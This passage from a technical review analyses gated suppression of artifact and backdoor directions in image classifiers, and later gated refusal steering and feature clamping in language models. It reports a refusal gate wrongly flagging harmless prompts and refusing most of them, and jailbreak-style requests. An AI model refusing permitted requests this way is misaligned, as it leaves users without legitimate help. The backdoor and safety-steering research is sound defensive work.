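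Repairing the direction would leave less accuracy loss on clean images for the gate to prevent. In the previous section's invented example, the gate was better than suppressing the artifact in every image up to a prevalence of about 66 percent. Suppose a better direction reduced the loss from 15 points to 1 across all clean images, and from 30 points to 2 on the clean images that the detector flags. With the same detector and the same gain on images with the artifact, the gate would be better only up to a prevalence of about 11 percent.

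## How often detectors miss the artifact, and what misses cost

A better direction helps only the images that the gate corrects, so the case for gating still depends on how many artifacts the detector misses. In one test, a gate kept only about a fifth of the benefit of suppression, even though its detector seemed accurate. The published accuracy figures for detectors may therefore be less reassuring than they look.

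### Accuracy on held-out images

The detectors of Bareeva and colleagues had the following accuracy on held-out images, in percent:

| Artifact | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box (birds) | 94.1 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| Ten background objects (birds) | 94.0–97.5 | 88.6–95.7 | 91.8–94.4 |
| Reflection (skin) | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.8 |
| Band-aid (skin) | 95.9 | 100 | 95.9 |
| Skin marker (skin) | 100 | 96.7 | 100 |

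These figures don't show sensitivity, because accuracy combines misses with false alarms. Bareeva and colleagues allowed up to five clean images for each one with the artifact. At that ratio, a detector that never flagged anything would be 83.3 percent accurate. VGG16's reflection detector was wrong on 6.6 percent of its held-out images. At that ratio, it could have missed anywhere from none of the reflections, if every error was a false alarm, to about 40 percent, if every error was a miss.

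The held-out sets also seem to have been small. The three accuracies for reflections are consistent with one, four and five errors on a set of 61 images. At a ratio of five images without reflections to one with, only about ten of the 61 would show a reflection, which is too few to estimate sensitivity well.

The bird experiments give a better estimate of one detector's sensitivity. Suppression makes the backdoored ResNet18 assign every bird to class 0, which is the correct class for all 33 test birds with a green box. With the artifact gate, the network got one of these birds wrong, so the detector must have missed it. The detector may also have missed some of the four that the network classified correctly without suppression. Its sensitivity was therefore between 85 and 97 percent.

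### Rankings and rare artifacts

Pahde and colleagues evaluated detection without choosing a cut-off. They ranked unseen test images by their position along an SVM-based CAV and scored the ranking in two ways:

- AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the AUC of earlier sections: here, the probability that a random image with the artifact ranks above a random clean one.
- Average precision (AP) depends on the images near the top of the ranking. At each image with the artifact, one computes the precision, which is the share of images down to that point that contain the artifact. AP is the mean of these values.

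For band-aids and brightened X-rays, both measures were at least 0.97 in every layer of VGG16 and ResNet50 that they tested. For pacemakers and timestamps, the layer mattered much more, as the results for VGG16 show:

| Convolutional layer | Pacemaker AUROC | Pacemaker AP | Timestamp AUROC | Timestamp AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 7th | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
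| 10th | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 13th (last) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The last two timestamp rows have the same AUROC but very different APs, even though they use the same test images. This can happen because AP gives more weight to the top of the ranking, while AUROC counts every wrongly ordered pair of images equally. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain an artifact, and a detector ranks 20 clean images first, then the 10 with the artifact, then the remaining clean images. Only 2 percent of the clean images rank above those with the artifact, so the AUROC is 0.98. But precision rises only from 1/21 at the first image with the artifact to 10/30 at the last, so the AP is 0.21. If the detector instead ranked nine of the 10 first and put the last one below 200 clean images, the AUROC would still be 0.98, but the AP would be 0.90.

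Unlike AUROC, AP also depends on prevalence, so a rare artifact can have a low AP even when the AUROC is high. If half of the 1,000 images contained the artifact and 2 percent of the clean ones ranked above all the images with the artifact, the AUROC would still be 0.98, but the AP would be 0.92 instead of 0.21.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, gives a similar example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an AP of 0.32. It recommends reporting both if there is no clear reason to prefer one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common view that the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates, is generally better for rare classes. They also show that this area can give more weight to improvements in subgroups where the class is more common.

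A gate can catch every image with the artifact even when its AP is low. If 20 of 1,000 clean images rank just above the 10 with the artifact, a cut-off below all 30 gives a sensitivity of 100 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent. AP is low because two-thirds of the flagged images are clean. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much suppression helps the 10 and harms the 20, which none of these measures includes.

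Labelling errors can also lower AP. Pahde and colleagues looked at high-scoring images labelled clean and found natural artifacts that resembled the inserted circles and timestamps. The detector was arguably right to score these images highly, but they count as errors at the top of the ranking, where errors reduce AP most.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many artifacts. In *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a gate for skin conductance recordings that adds a learned correction, scaled by the estimated probability of an artifact. The detector's median AUROC was 0.94, but at a cut-off where 80 percent of the flagged samples were real artifacts, it found only 43.5 percent of all artifact samples. They used this cut-off to estimate how common artifacts were, not to run their gate. A hard gate,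 which corrects only flagged samples, would leave more than half of the artifact samples uncorrected at the same cut-off.

They also inserted known artifacts into recordings from a virtual-reality task. Repairing the signal exactly where the artifacts were inserted raised one classifier's accuracy by 3.3 points. The gate raised it by 1.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.1 to 3.3. Missed artifacts may not explain the whole difference, because the gate also repaired the signal differently and had less context than it was designed to use.

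### A gate that kept a fifth of the gain

The clearest evidence that misses lower accuracy comes from the biased ISIC2019 test set, in which Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | No suppression | P-ClArC | Class gate | Artifact gate | Combined gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
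| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

On VGG16, P-ClArC gained 36.7 points and the artifact gate gained 7.5, or 20 percent as much. If the detector had flagged 93.4 percent of these images, in line with its held-out accuracy, and the gain had been the same for all of them, the gate would have reached about 54 percent.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also suggests that the artifact gate missed many reflections. It attributed 46.3 percent of each prediction to the reflection's region without correction, 21.1 percent with P-ClArC, and 38.6 percent with the artifact gate.

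However, some of the shortfall may arise because a gate removes fewer directions than P-ClArC does. P-ClArC removed the directions of all three skin artifacts from every image, while a perfect artifact gate would remove only the reflection direction from an image that contains only a reflection. If removing the other two contributed to P-ClArC's gain, even perfect detection wouldn't have recovered all of it. The 20 percent is therefore not an estimate of the detector's sensitivity.

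The gain was also less useful than it looks. EfficientNet-B0 with P-ClArC seems to have reached 51.7 percent accuracy here by again giving every image the most common label, and VGG16 with P-ClArC was only 5.1 points more accurate. VGG16's F1 score was 17.7 percent without suppression, 24.3 percent with P-ClArC, 32.1 percent with the class gate, and 15.4 percent with the artifact gate.

### Why the detector probably failed

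Bareeva and colleagues don't investigate why the detector missed so many reflections. The most likely explanation is that the test reflections looked different from those it had learned. The detector was trained on images with natural reflections, but for the test set, Bareeva and colleagues cut reflections out of some images, using a relevance heatmap as a soft mask, and blended them into others.

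The suppression didn't have this problem, because its direction came from images made in the same way as the test set. In VGG16, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the change in activations that a pasted reflection causes. The weights of an SVM trained on natural reflections, as the detector was, had a similarity of 0.43 with that change. A pasted reflection therefore tended to raise the detector's score, but perhaps not by enough to reach the cut-off. If so, a lower cut-off would have caught more pasted reflections.

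The detector may also have learned a shortcut. Natural reflections in ISIC2019 occur mainly in images of benign keratosis, so a detector can do fairly well by recognising keratosis. The held-out images have the same correlation, so testing on them wouldn't reveal the problem. The biased test set has reflections in every class, and a detector that relies on this shortcut would miss many of those on moles and melanomas. Measuring the detector's sensitivity separately for each diagnosis would show whether this happened.

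Either explanation would make held-out accuracy a poor guide to performance on the biased set, and the three networks fit this. The combined gate adds the detector to the class gate's condition, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the detector costs:

| Network | Detector's held-out accuracy | Gain with class gate | Gain with combined gate | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.4% | 9.4 points | 0.2 points | 2% |
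| VGG16 | 93.4% | 27.6 points | 7.3 points | 26% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8% | 7.8 points | 5.1 points | 65% |

Using the detector with the highest held-out accuracy preserved the least of the gain. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, and the combined gate also removes fewer directions from each image. But the results in the table don't support using held-out accuracy as a measure of sensitivity to pasted reflections.

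A detector can still catch artifacts that look different from those it was trained on. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, used simulated artifacts such as motion and noise to train a detector for brain scans. On 148 scans from a benchmark with real motion, it had an AUROC of 0.983 and correctly identified 96 percent of the clean scans as clean. Their results label the model "fine-tuned", so it may have seen some real motion artifacts too.

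They trained their detector differently from the reflection detector, which probably helped. They trained on 60 percent of their roughly 170,000 scans, corrupting a random half of those during training. The artifacts were therefore unrelated to the patient's anatomy or diagnosis, so the detector could not use the kind of shortcut described above. They also trained the detector together with the network that supplied its activations, whereas Bareeva and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to a fixed network.

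### The break-even prevalence from measured results

The cost formula from the section on detector errors can now use measured values for VGG16 instead of invented ones. P-ClArC gained 36.7 points on biased images and lost 15.7 on clean ones. The artifact gate gained 7.5 and lost 0.3. The gate is therefore better than P-ClArC at a prevalence π if

(1 − π)(15.7 − 0.3) > π(36.7 − 7.5)

which holds below a prevalence of about 35 percent. If the gate had kept 93.4 percent of P-ClArC's gain, the break-even prevalence would have been about 86 percent. Someone who used the held-out accuracy as an estimate of sensitivity would thus have greatly overestimated the range in which the gate is the better choice.

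Prevalence must also be above about 4 percent for the artifact gate to be better than no correction. This lower limit is uncertain because it depends on the clean loss of 0.3 points. If the true loss were 1 point, the lower limit would be about 12 percent, while the upper limit would hardly change.

The class gate is useful over a much wider range of prevalence in VGG16. It gained 27.6 points on biased images and lost 1.3 on clean ones, so it is better than the artifact gate above a prevalence of about 5 percent and better than P-ClArC up to about 61 percent.

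These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- Pasted reflections are as hard to detect as the reflections the network will meet in use, and affect its predictions as much.
- The artifact is equally common in every class, as in the biased test set. If reflections remained concentrated in benign keratosis, the shortcut would often give the right answer and suppression would gain less.
- All errors are equally serious.

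The first assumption probably underestimates the gate, because the gate's detector was trained on natural reflections. If the detector finds them more reliably than assumed, the break-even prevalence is higher than 35 percent.

The upper limit hardly matters for reflections in ISIC2019. If the held-out set had 61 images, the detector's whole dataset had about 305. Between 50 and 150 of these would have shown a reflection, depending on the ratio of reflection images to clean ones. Bareeva and colleagues used all the reflections they had found among 25,331 images, so the known prevalence would be below 1 percent. At that level, leaving VGG16 uncorrected gives the highest overall accuracy. Colourful patches are far more common, appearing in about 43 percent of the data described at the start. If the VGG16 figures applied to them, P-ClArC would be better than the artifact gate, but the class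 gate would be better than both.

### When a miss does no harm

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on biased images by 5.0 points in ResNet18 and 6.2 points in EfficientNet-B0. It also lowered accuracy on clean images, so it was worse than no correction at every artifact prevalence. On average, these networks therefore classify a biased image more accurately when the detector misses the artifact than when the image receives the full P-ClArC correction.

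The class gate did best on biased images in both networks, probably because the predicted class indicates whether the reflection caused an error. The gate removes the reflection direction only when the network predicts benign keratosis, the class that reflections push it towards. If the network still predicts melanoma, the reflection probably hasn't changed the answer, so suppressing it would help little. The gate also needs no detector, so it doesn't matter whether the reflection looks natural.

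Adding the clean results gives a different best policy for each network:

| Network | No correction | Artifact gate | Combined gate | Class gate | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | never | never | never | any prevalence | never |
| VGG16 | below 4% | 4–5% | never | 5–61% | above 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | below 15% | never | 15–68% | above 68% | never |

In EfficientNet-B0, the class gate loses 6.7 points on clean images, which outweighs its larger gain on images with the artifact unless the artifact is very common. The combined gate loses 0.9 points on clean images, so it is better at moderate prevalence even though it misses some artifacts. The table is based on the same assumptions as the VGG16 calculation, and some of its limits depend on differences of a few tenths of a point.

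### Why misses cost nothing in the medical study

The medical study by Pahde and colleagues points the other way. On test sets with the artifact in every image, the gated version was as accurate as P-ClArC without a gate. These are the results for VGG16:

| Dataset | No suppression | P-ClArC | Gated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HyperKvasir | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
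| CheXpert | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

In ResNet50, the two versions were also within 0.01 of each other on every dataset. If the gate had missed a tenth of the circles in VGG16's skin images, and suppressing those would have helped as much as suppressing the others, the gated version's accuracy would have been about 3 points lower than P-ClArC's, but it was slightly higher. A gate that flagged every image would also match P-ClArC on biased images, but it would lose 43 points on clean ones, as P-ClArC did, whereas this gate lost about one.

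The main difference from the reflection experiment is that Pahde and colleagues inserted the artifacts into both the training and test images, so any detector trained on that data had seen artifacts made the same way as those in the test. Bareeva and colleagues' bird experiments also used the same kind of object in training and testing, and the detector in ResNet18 found at least 85 percent of the boxes. This supports the view that the change in appearance, rather than gating itself, caused the failure in VGG16.

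The medical data also made it harder for a detector to rely on the diagnosis, because only a fifth of the melanoma images had the circle. A detector that only recognised melanomas would have raised many false alarms in training. Pahde and colleagues targeted a single inserted artifact in each dataset, so a flagged image should receive the same correction with or without the gate. With three skin artifacts, the gated and ungated corrections can differ even when the detector is right.

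The medical results therefore show how a gate performs when new artifacts look like the labelled ones, while the reflection results suggest what can happen when they don't. New artifacts could stop resembling the labelled ones if, for example, a hospital switched to band-aids of a different colour. Training the detector on both natural and pasted artifacts might make it less sensitive to such changes. Bareeva and colleagues already had images with pasted artifacts from estimating the directions, so they could have tried this without labelling more images.

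## Which clean inputs are falsely flagged, and how badly they are hurt

The detector may falsely flag the clean images that suppression damages most. If so, a detector that flags 5 percent of clean images would leave much more than 5 percent of the accuracy loss caused by suppressing the artifact in all of them. The invented example above assumed that suppression reduces accuracy twice as much on flagged clean images as on clean images overall.

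### Why flagged images tend to move further

The detector and the projection use the same layer, so a clean image that triggers the detector probably also lies far along the artifact direction. The example of two neurons with shared noise shows when this holds. The artifact direction is (1, 0), the clean mean is (0, 0), and the detector's score is the first activation minus 0.83 times the second. If the noise is normally distributed, flagging every score above 0.7 gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

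| Image | Activation | Detector score | Flagged | Distance the projection would move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the artifact | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Clean, white patch | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 |
| Clean, very bright | (2, 2) | 0.34 | no | 2 |
| Clean, low second activation | (0, −0.9) | 0.75 | yes | 0 |

The image with the white patch fits the critics' argument, but the other two clean images don't. Suppression would change the bright image the most, but that image isn't flagged. The last image is falsely flagged, but suppression has no effect on it.

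On average, flagged images do move further. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the clean activations, and suppose images with the artifact vary in the same way. The best linear detector then has weights *w* proportional to Σ⁻¹*v*. With *w* = Σ⁻¹*v*, the covariance between an image's detector score and its position along *v* is

wᵀΣv = vᵀΣ⁻¹Σv = vᵀv = 1

This correlation is positive whatever the noise looks like, so even the best linear detector tends to flag clean images that lie further along the artifact direction. In the example, the correlation is 0.55, and the flagged clean images lie 0.88 units along that direction on average, almost as far as the artifact moves an image.

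Using separate directions for detection and suppression weakens the link. If the gate in the example used the artifact direction for detection at the same false-positive rate, the flagged clean images would lie 1.60 units along that direction on average, and the gate would detect only about a third of the artifacts instead of three-quarters.

A large shift can help or harm a falsely flagged image. Most of these images lie on the artifact's side of the clean mean, so the projection moves them in the same direction, usually away from the class that the artifact indicates. For reflections in skin images, that class is benign keratosis. A clean keratosis with a pale patch may lose some evidence for its correct label, but a clean melanoma that the network mistook for a keratosis because of such a patch may then be classified correctly. The average accuracy loss among flagged clean images can hide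 gains in one class and larger losses in another.

### Clean images that resemble the artifact

Suppressing the reflection direction would affect clean ISIC images with pale skin or white patches most, but this doesn't show that the detector flags them. Bareeva and colleagues show heatmaps for a few clean images that strongly activate an artifact direction. P-ClArC suppressed the direction in these images, while the combined gate left them unchanged. These examples don't show how often the detector alone would flag such images, because there are only a few and the combined gate also depends on the predicted class.

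In the ResNet18 with the green-box backdoor, any clean class-1 bird that the detector flags becomes an error, and the artifact gate reduced the number of correct predictions by only two. Even if some false alarms corrected earlier mistakes, the detector flagged at most four of the 100 clean class-1 birds. These birds lay much further along the box direction than class-0 birds did, so the detector rarely flagged the images that suppression would have harmed.

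The result was less favourable on VGG16, where suppression pushed every bird to class 1 and the detector flagged six to eight of the 67 clean class-0 birds (9 to 12 percent).

The training data may explain the difference, because every box in it appeared next to a class-0 bird. A detector could therefore weakly associate class-0 features with the box and flag class-0 birds more often than class-1 birds. The class that suppression hurts more would then be flagged less often in ResNet18, where it is class 1, and more often in VGG16, where it is class 0.

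Clean images can also lie along an artifact direction without looking like the artifact. Erogullari and colleagues found that concepts that often occur together in a collection of celebrity faces have similar directions. Beards and neckties, for example, both occur mostly in pictures of men. If neckties were the artifact, suppressing them could also affect bearded men without neckties.

### False alarms that are really label errors

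Some images counted as false alarms do contain the artifact. Besides the unlabelled rulers and pacemakers described earlier, Pahde and colleagues found a high-scoring "clean" skin image with barely visible ink from a skin marker.

Images wrongly labelled clean can make up most of the apparent false alarms even if they are rare in the dataset. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images labelled clean contain an artifact. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent flags 18 of these and about 10 of the 980 that are really clean. Its false-positive rate appears to be 2.8 percent, although nearly two-thirds of the flagged images contain the artifact.

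Label errors also distort the measured harm. If an unlabelled ruler had helped the network reach the right answer, suppressing it could make the answer wrong. This would count as accuracy loss on clean data, even though the correction worked as intended. Someone would have to inspect the flagged images to distinguish these errors from real harm to clean images. There are usually few flagged images, so this should be much less work than relabelling the dataset.

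### Detectors that also learn the class

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect false alarms to concentrate in one class. A probing classifier, or probe, is trained to find a concept in a network's activations, as a gate's detector is. The paper proves that a probe can use features of the main task even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

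The reason is that a linear SVM looks for the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training examples. An invented dataset with one feature for the class and one for the artifact shows the effect:

| Training image | Class feature | Artifact feature |
|---|---|---|
| With artifact, faint | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, slightly artifact-like | −1 | −1 |
| With artifact, obvious | −1 | 3 |
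| Clean, obviously so | 1 | −3 |

A detector using only the artifact feature would classify all four images correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both features equally widens the margin to 1.41, because the class feature helps with the two difficult images. The SVM therefore weights the two features equally.

The false flags appear on new images. For example, if a clean image has an artifact feature of −0.5, slightly closer to the boundary than any clean training image, the detector flags it when its class feature is 1 but not when its class feature is −1. A detector that used only the artifact feature would not flag it in either case.

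The proof assumes that the network's activations stay fixed while the probe is trained. Kumar and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, but it holds for R-ClArC's detectors. The proof also assumes that the data are perfectly separable and that the concept and the task have separate features, conditions that real layers rarely meet.

They also show that projecting out the probe's weights can mix the concept with task features or remove the task features. To test this, they trained text classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier had to recognise whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Repeated projection reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing whenever the concept was correlated with the label. This result applies less directly to R-ClArC,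 which projects out a pattern CAV instead of the detector's weights and does so only once.

Kumar and colleagues propose a score that could reveal the problem in a detector. It uses the examples that break the correlation, which for reflections would be clean keratoses and other lesions with reflections:

score = |1 − accuracy of the detector / accuracy of a reference detector|

The reference detector is trained on images of a single class, so it can't use the class as a clue. If the ordinary detector is 60 percent accurate on these examples and the reference detector 90 percent, the score is 0.33. Neither of the two studies that tested R-ClArC reports such a comparison.

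### Ten detectors at once

False alarms should add up when a gate looks for many artifacts. If ten independent detectors each have a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the share of clean images that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

The detectors for the ten background objects in the bird data had held-out error rates of 2.5 to 11.4 percent. If these were also their false-positive rates, and the detectors were independent, the gate would flag between 35 and 50 percent of clean birds, depending on the network. Yet the artifact gate lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points in ResNet18, 4.2 in VGG16 and 3.7 in EfficientNet-B0.

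One possible reason is that the detectors partly learned to recognise class 0, the only class in which the objects appeared. At five object-free images for every image with the object, object-free class-0 birds would make up only 4 to 6 percent of a held-out set. A detector that flagged every class-0 bird and no others would be wrong only on these, so its accuracy would be 94 to 96 percent, similar to the reported figures. Ten such detectors would all flag the same birds, which in the clean test set would be the 34 class-0 birds out of 934, or under 4 percent.

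The results for the combined gate help to test this. It makes the same corrections as the artifact gate, but only to birds that the network assigns to class 0. Comparing the two gates therefore shows where the artifact gate's errors came from. The table gives the net number of correct predictions lost among the 934 clean birds:

| Network | Artifact gate, total | Birds first assigned to class 0 | Birds first assigned to other classes |
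|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG16 | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 35 | 30 | 5 |

In EfficientNet-B0, the 30 lost predictions in the class-0 column must have been correct predictions of class 0. The ten detectors together therefore flagged at least 30 of the 34 clean class-0 birds, or 88 percent. Only five correct predictions were lost among the birds assigned to other classes, so most of the harmful false alarms were in the class that the detectors had learned to associate with the objects.

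The results for the other two networks don't show whether their detectors had the same bias, because suppression pushed nearly all of their birds towards class 0, so flagging a clean class-0 bird did no harm. Their losses came from other classes, and VGG16 lost more birds from those classes than the class-0 explanation would predict.

A false alarm also usually removes fewer directions than P-ClArC does. If ten independent detectors each have a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a clean bird image with at least one false flag is flagged for 1.25 objects on average. The gate would then usually remove one or two directions instead of ten, and removing so few may not change the prediction.

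The detectors are also unlikely to be independent. Bareeva and colleagues report that four of the ten object directions in EfficientNet-B0 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.77 with class 2 and at most −0.73 with class 4. A bird that lies far along one of these directions probably lies far along the others. If the detectors overlap in the same way, they will tend to flag the same birds. Fewer birds will then be affected, but each will lose more directions.

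### Losses that average accuracy hides

Average accuracy can hide large losses in a small class. With EfficientNet-B0, the artifact gate made at least 30 of the 34 predictions for clean class-0 birds wrong, but overall clean accuracy fell by only 3.7 points because so few clean birds belonged to that class. The F1 score, which appears to give each class equal weight, fell by 9.2 points.

In the ISIC experiments, F1 fell more than accuracy too, but the difference was small:

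| Network | Drop in clean accuracy | Drop in F1 | Drop in one class's F1 if it took the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| VGG16 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 18 |

The last column is an upper estimate that assumes the other seven classes stayed the same. Bareeva and colleagues don't report results by class, so the loss could be spread evenly or fall mostly on one diagnosis.

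F1 wouldn't reveal harm to a group of patients who are spread across the classes. A drop of 0.3 points in overall accuracy could mean a 10-point drop for 3 percent of patients and no change for anyone else. Skin tone is an obvious characteristic to check, because at least one network represents pale skin and reflections similarly. Pahde and colleagues also warn that a network's representation of the colour patterns in lesions may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. Neither they nor Bareeva and colleagues report the gate's accuracy by skin tone.

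Retraining the detector could also change which patients are affected. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues found that the weights of linear classifiers depend on the regularisation strength and the random seed, especially when there is little training data. Two detectors with the same accuracy could therefore flag different clean images.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) describes a gate that makes a language model refuse harmful requests, and reports both how often the detector raised false alarms and what the gate then did. A linear probe scores each prompt once. If the probe classifies the prompt as harmful, the gate adds a "refusal direction" to the model's activations while the model writes its answer. The gate is built like R-ClArC, with a trained classifier for detection and a difference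 of means for the intervention, except that it adds a direction instead of removing one.

On OR-Bench-hard, a difficult set of harmless prompts, the detector wrongly flagged 21 percent, and the model with the gate refused 94 percent of those. The refusal rate across the whole set rose from 32.5 to 46.3 percent. This 13.8-point increase is about two-thirds of the 21 percent flagged. The model would probably have refused most of the other flagged prompts anyway.

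A false alarm therefore did a lot of harm, but perhaps no more than steering an ordinary harmless prompt. On an easier set, XSTest, steering every prompt without a detector raised the refusal rate from 12 to 86 percent. Steering this strong makes the model refuse almost anything, whether or not the prompt resembles a harmful one. But the two sets of prompts differ, so the comparison is rough.

The false alarms appeared only when Bosco and Srinivasan tested the detector on harder prompts from another source. On the easier set, the detector flagged almost none of the harmless prompts, and the gate didn't increase refusals at all. Those results alone would have been misleading, because they had trained the detector on the same kind of prompt.

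Training on look-alikes can remove some of these errors. An earlier version of the detector flagged 78 percent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The rate fell to zero after Bosco and Srinivasan added such requests to the training data as harmless examples. A reflection detector could similarly be trained on many images of pale skin and white patches without reflections, including enough keratoses that the detector can't use the diagnosis as a clue.

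## Whether gates pick the right inputs or only intervene less often

A gate can protect accuracy on clean data without detecting anything, because it intervenes less often. Suppressing the artifact in a random tenth of images would avoid, on average, 90 percent of the clean-data accuracy loss caused by suppressing it in every image. To show that a detector helps, researchers have to compare its gate with one that intervenes just as often at random.

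### What random gating achieves

Suppose a gate suppresses the artifact in a random share r of all images. Because the choice is random, the corrected images are typical of their group, so the clean ones lose c points of accuracy on average and those with the artifact gain g. Averaged over all images in each group, the loss is r·c and the gain is r·g. Raising r from 0 to 1 therefore moves the results in a straight line from the uncorrected network to ungated suppression.

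A real gate corrects a share s of the images with the artifact and a share f of the clean ones, so its overall rate is r = πs + (1 − π)f. Combining this with the earlier cost formula gives its advantage over random gating at the same rate:

π(1 − π)(s − f)(g + c) − (1 − π)f(c_F − c)

The first term is zero if the detector flags both kinds of image equally often. The second term is a penalty if the clean images the detector flags lose more accuracy than clean images in general.

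In the invented example with a prevalence of 5 percent, the gate corrects 8.75 percent of images:

| Policy | Clean loss | Gain on images with the artifact | Net change per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 15 points | 35 points | −1,250 |
| Random gate | 1.3 points | 3.1 points | −109 |
| Gate with detector | 1.5 points | 28 points | −2.5 |

The random gate has the smaller clean loss. Only the gain on images with the artifact reveals that the detector is useful.

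A gate can beat random gating and still do worse than no correction. This can happen when suppression harms images with the artifact, so that g is negative, but g + c is still positive.

### Applying the baseline to the image results

The results above from Bareeva and colleagues and from Pahde and colleagues don't include a random gate, but they are enough to calculate how one would have performed on average. A random gate would give each image either its original prediction or its ungated one. The last column below shows the clean loss of a random gate with the same gain as the real one. All rows are for VGG16, and values are in points.

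| Artifact and gate | Gain, ungated | Gain, gated | Clean loss, gated | Clean loss, random gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, class gate | 36.7 | 27.6 | 1.3 | 11.8 |
| Reflection, artifact gate | 36.7 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Circle | 33 | 34 | 1 | 43 |
| Timestamp | 21 | 22 | 0 | 19 |
| Brightened X-ray | 25 | 25 | 0 | 6 |

For the last three artifacts, a random gate would have to correct essentially every image to match the gain, so intervening less often can't explain those results. The reflection results are less conclusive, because some of the gates' advantage could come from removing fewer directions per image.

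Selecting the right images isn't enough if the correction itself is harmful. In ResNet18, suppression lowered accuracy even on images with reflections. The artifact gate did select the right images, since it lost 0.3 points on clean ones, whereas a random gate that did as much damage to images with reflections would correct 78 percent of all images and lose about 17 points on clean ones.

### Gated steering in language models

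Researchers have tested gated edits more widely in language models. Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it generates text, to make a behaviour more or less likely.

Some gated results are too selective for a random gate to explain. For example, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) reports that gated steering raised one model's refusal rate from 19.3 to 83.3 percent on harmful prompts but only from 1.0 to 2.4 percent on harmless ones. Ungated steering raised refusals on both.

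Weakening the edit on every input is another way to intervene less. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of steering away from toxic text and compared methods at equal levels of toxicity. On both models tested, a hard gate and a graded gate gave lower perplexity than ungated steering, so gating worked better than turning the steering down. On a test of general knowledge, however, one of the models scored about the same with every method over most of the range.

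### A theorem about gated clamping

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. Many features correspond to recognisable topics. Clamping a feature means fixing its strength at a set value, here a negative number, to stop the model from using information it learned about a topic.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, developed a gated version called Dynamic SAE Guardrails. It selects features that are much more active on dangerous text than on ordinary text. It then computes ρ(x), the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an input x on which at least one selected feature is active. If ρ(x) exceeds a threshold τ, it clamps all the selected features throughout the input. Static clamping, the ungated alternative, clamps a selected feature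 wherever it is active, so it alters every input with ρ(x) above zero.

The paper proves that the gate is better than static clamping under a separation condition. There must be a threshold τ* for which

- no target input has 0 < ρ(x) ≤ τ*, and
- some other inputs do.

With that threshold, the gate alters as many target inputs as static clamping but fewer non-target inputs, because it skips exactly the inputs with ρ(x) between 0 and τ*. The condition guarantees that none of those are targets.

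In the terms used for artifacts, this means lowering the false-positive rate without lowering sensitivity. The theorem assumes that the detector makes no extra misses, which critics of gating doubt. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that without this condition, gating can also reduce the share of target inputs it alters. The theorem also covers only the number of inputs altered, not the damage to them. A flagged input may be damaged more by the gate, which clamps the features on every token, than by static clamping.

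### What gated clamping achieved

Muhamed and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity, and on general-knowledge questions. They kept only questions that the original model answered correctly for every ordering of the four options, so that model scored 100 percent on each set. For each method, they chose the setting that removed as much dangerous knowledge as possible while keeping general accuracy at 99 percent or more.

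| Method | Dangerous biology | General questions | Dangerous cybersecurity | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier static clamping | 59.2 | 99.0 | 52.7 | 99.2 |
| Gated clamping | 29.6 | 99.3 | 26.7 | 99.7 |

Guessing would score 25 percent. If clamping can do no more than reduce the model to guessing, a gate that fired at random would have to clamp on about 94 percent of the biology questions to lower the score to 29.6 percent. It would then also clamp on about 94 percent of the general questions, and cause nearly all the side effects of clamping on every input.

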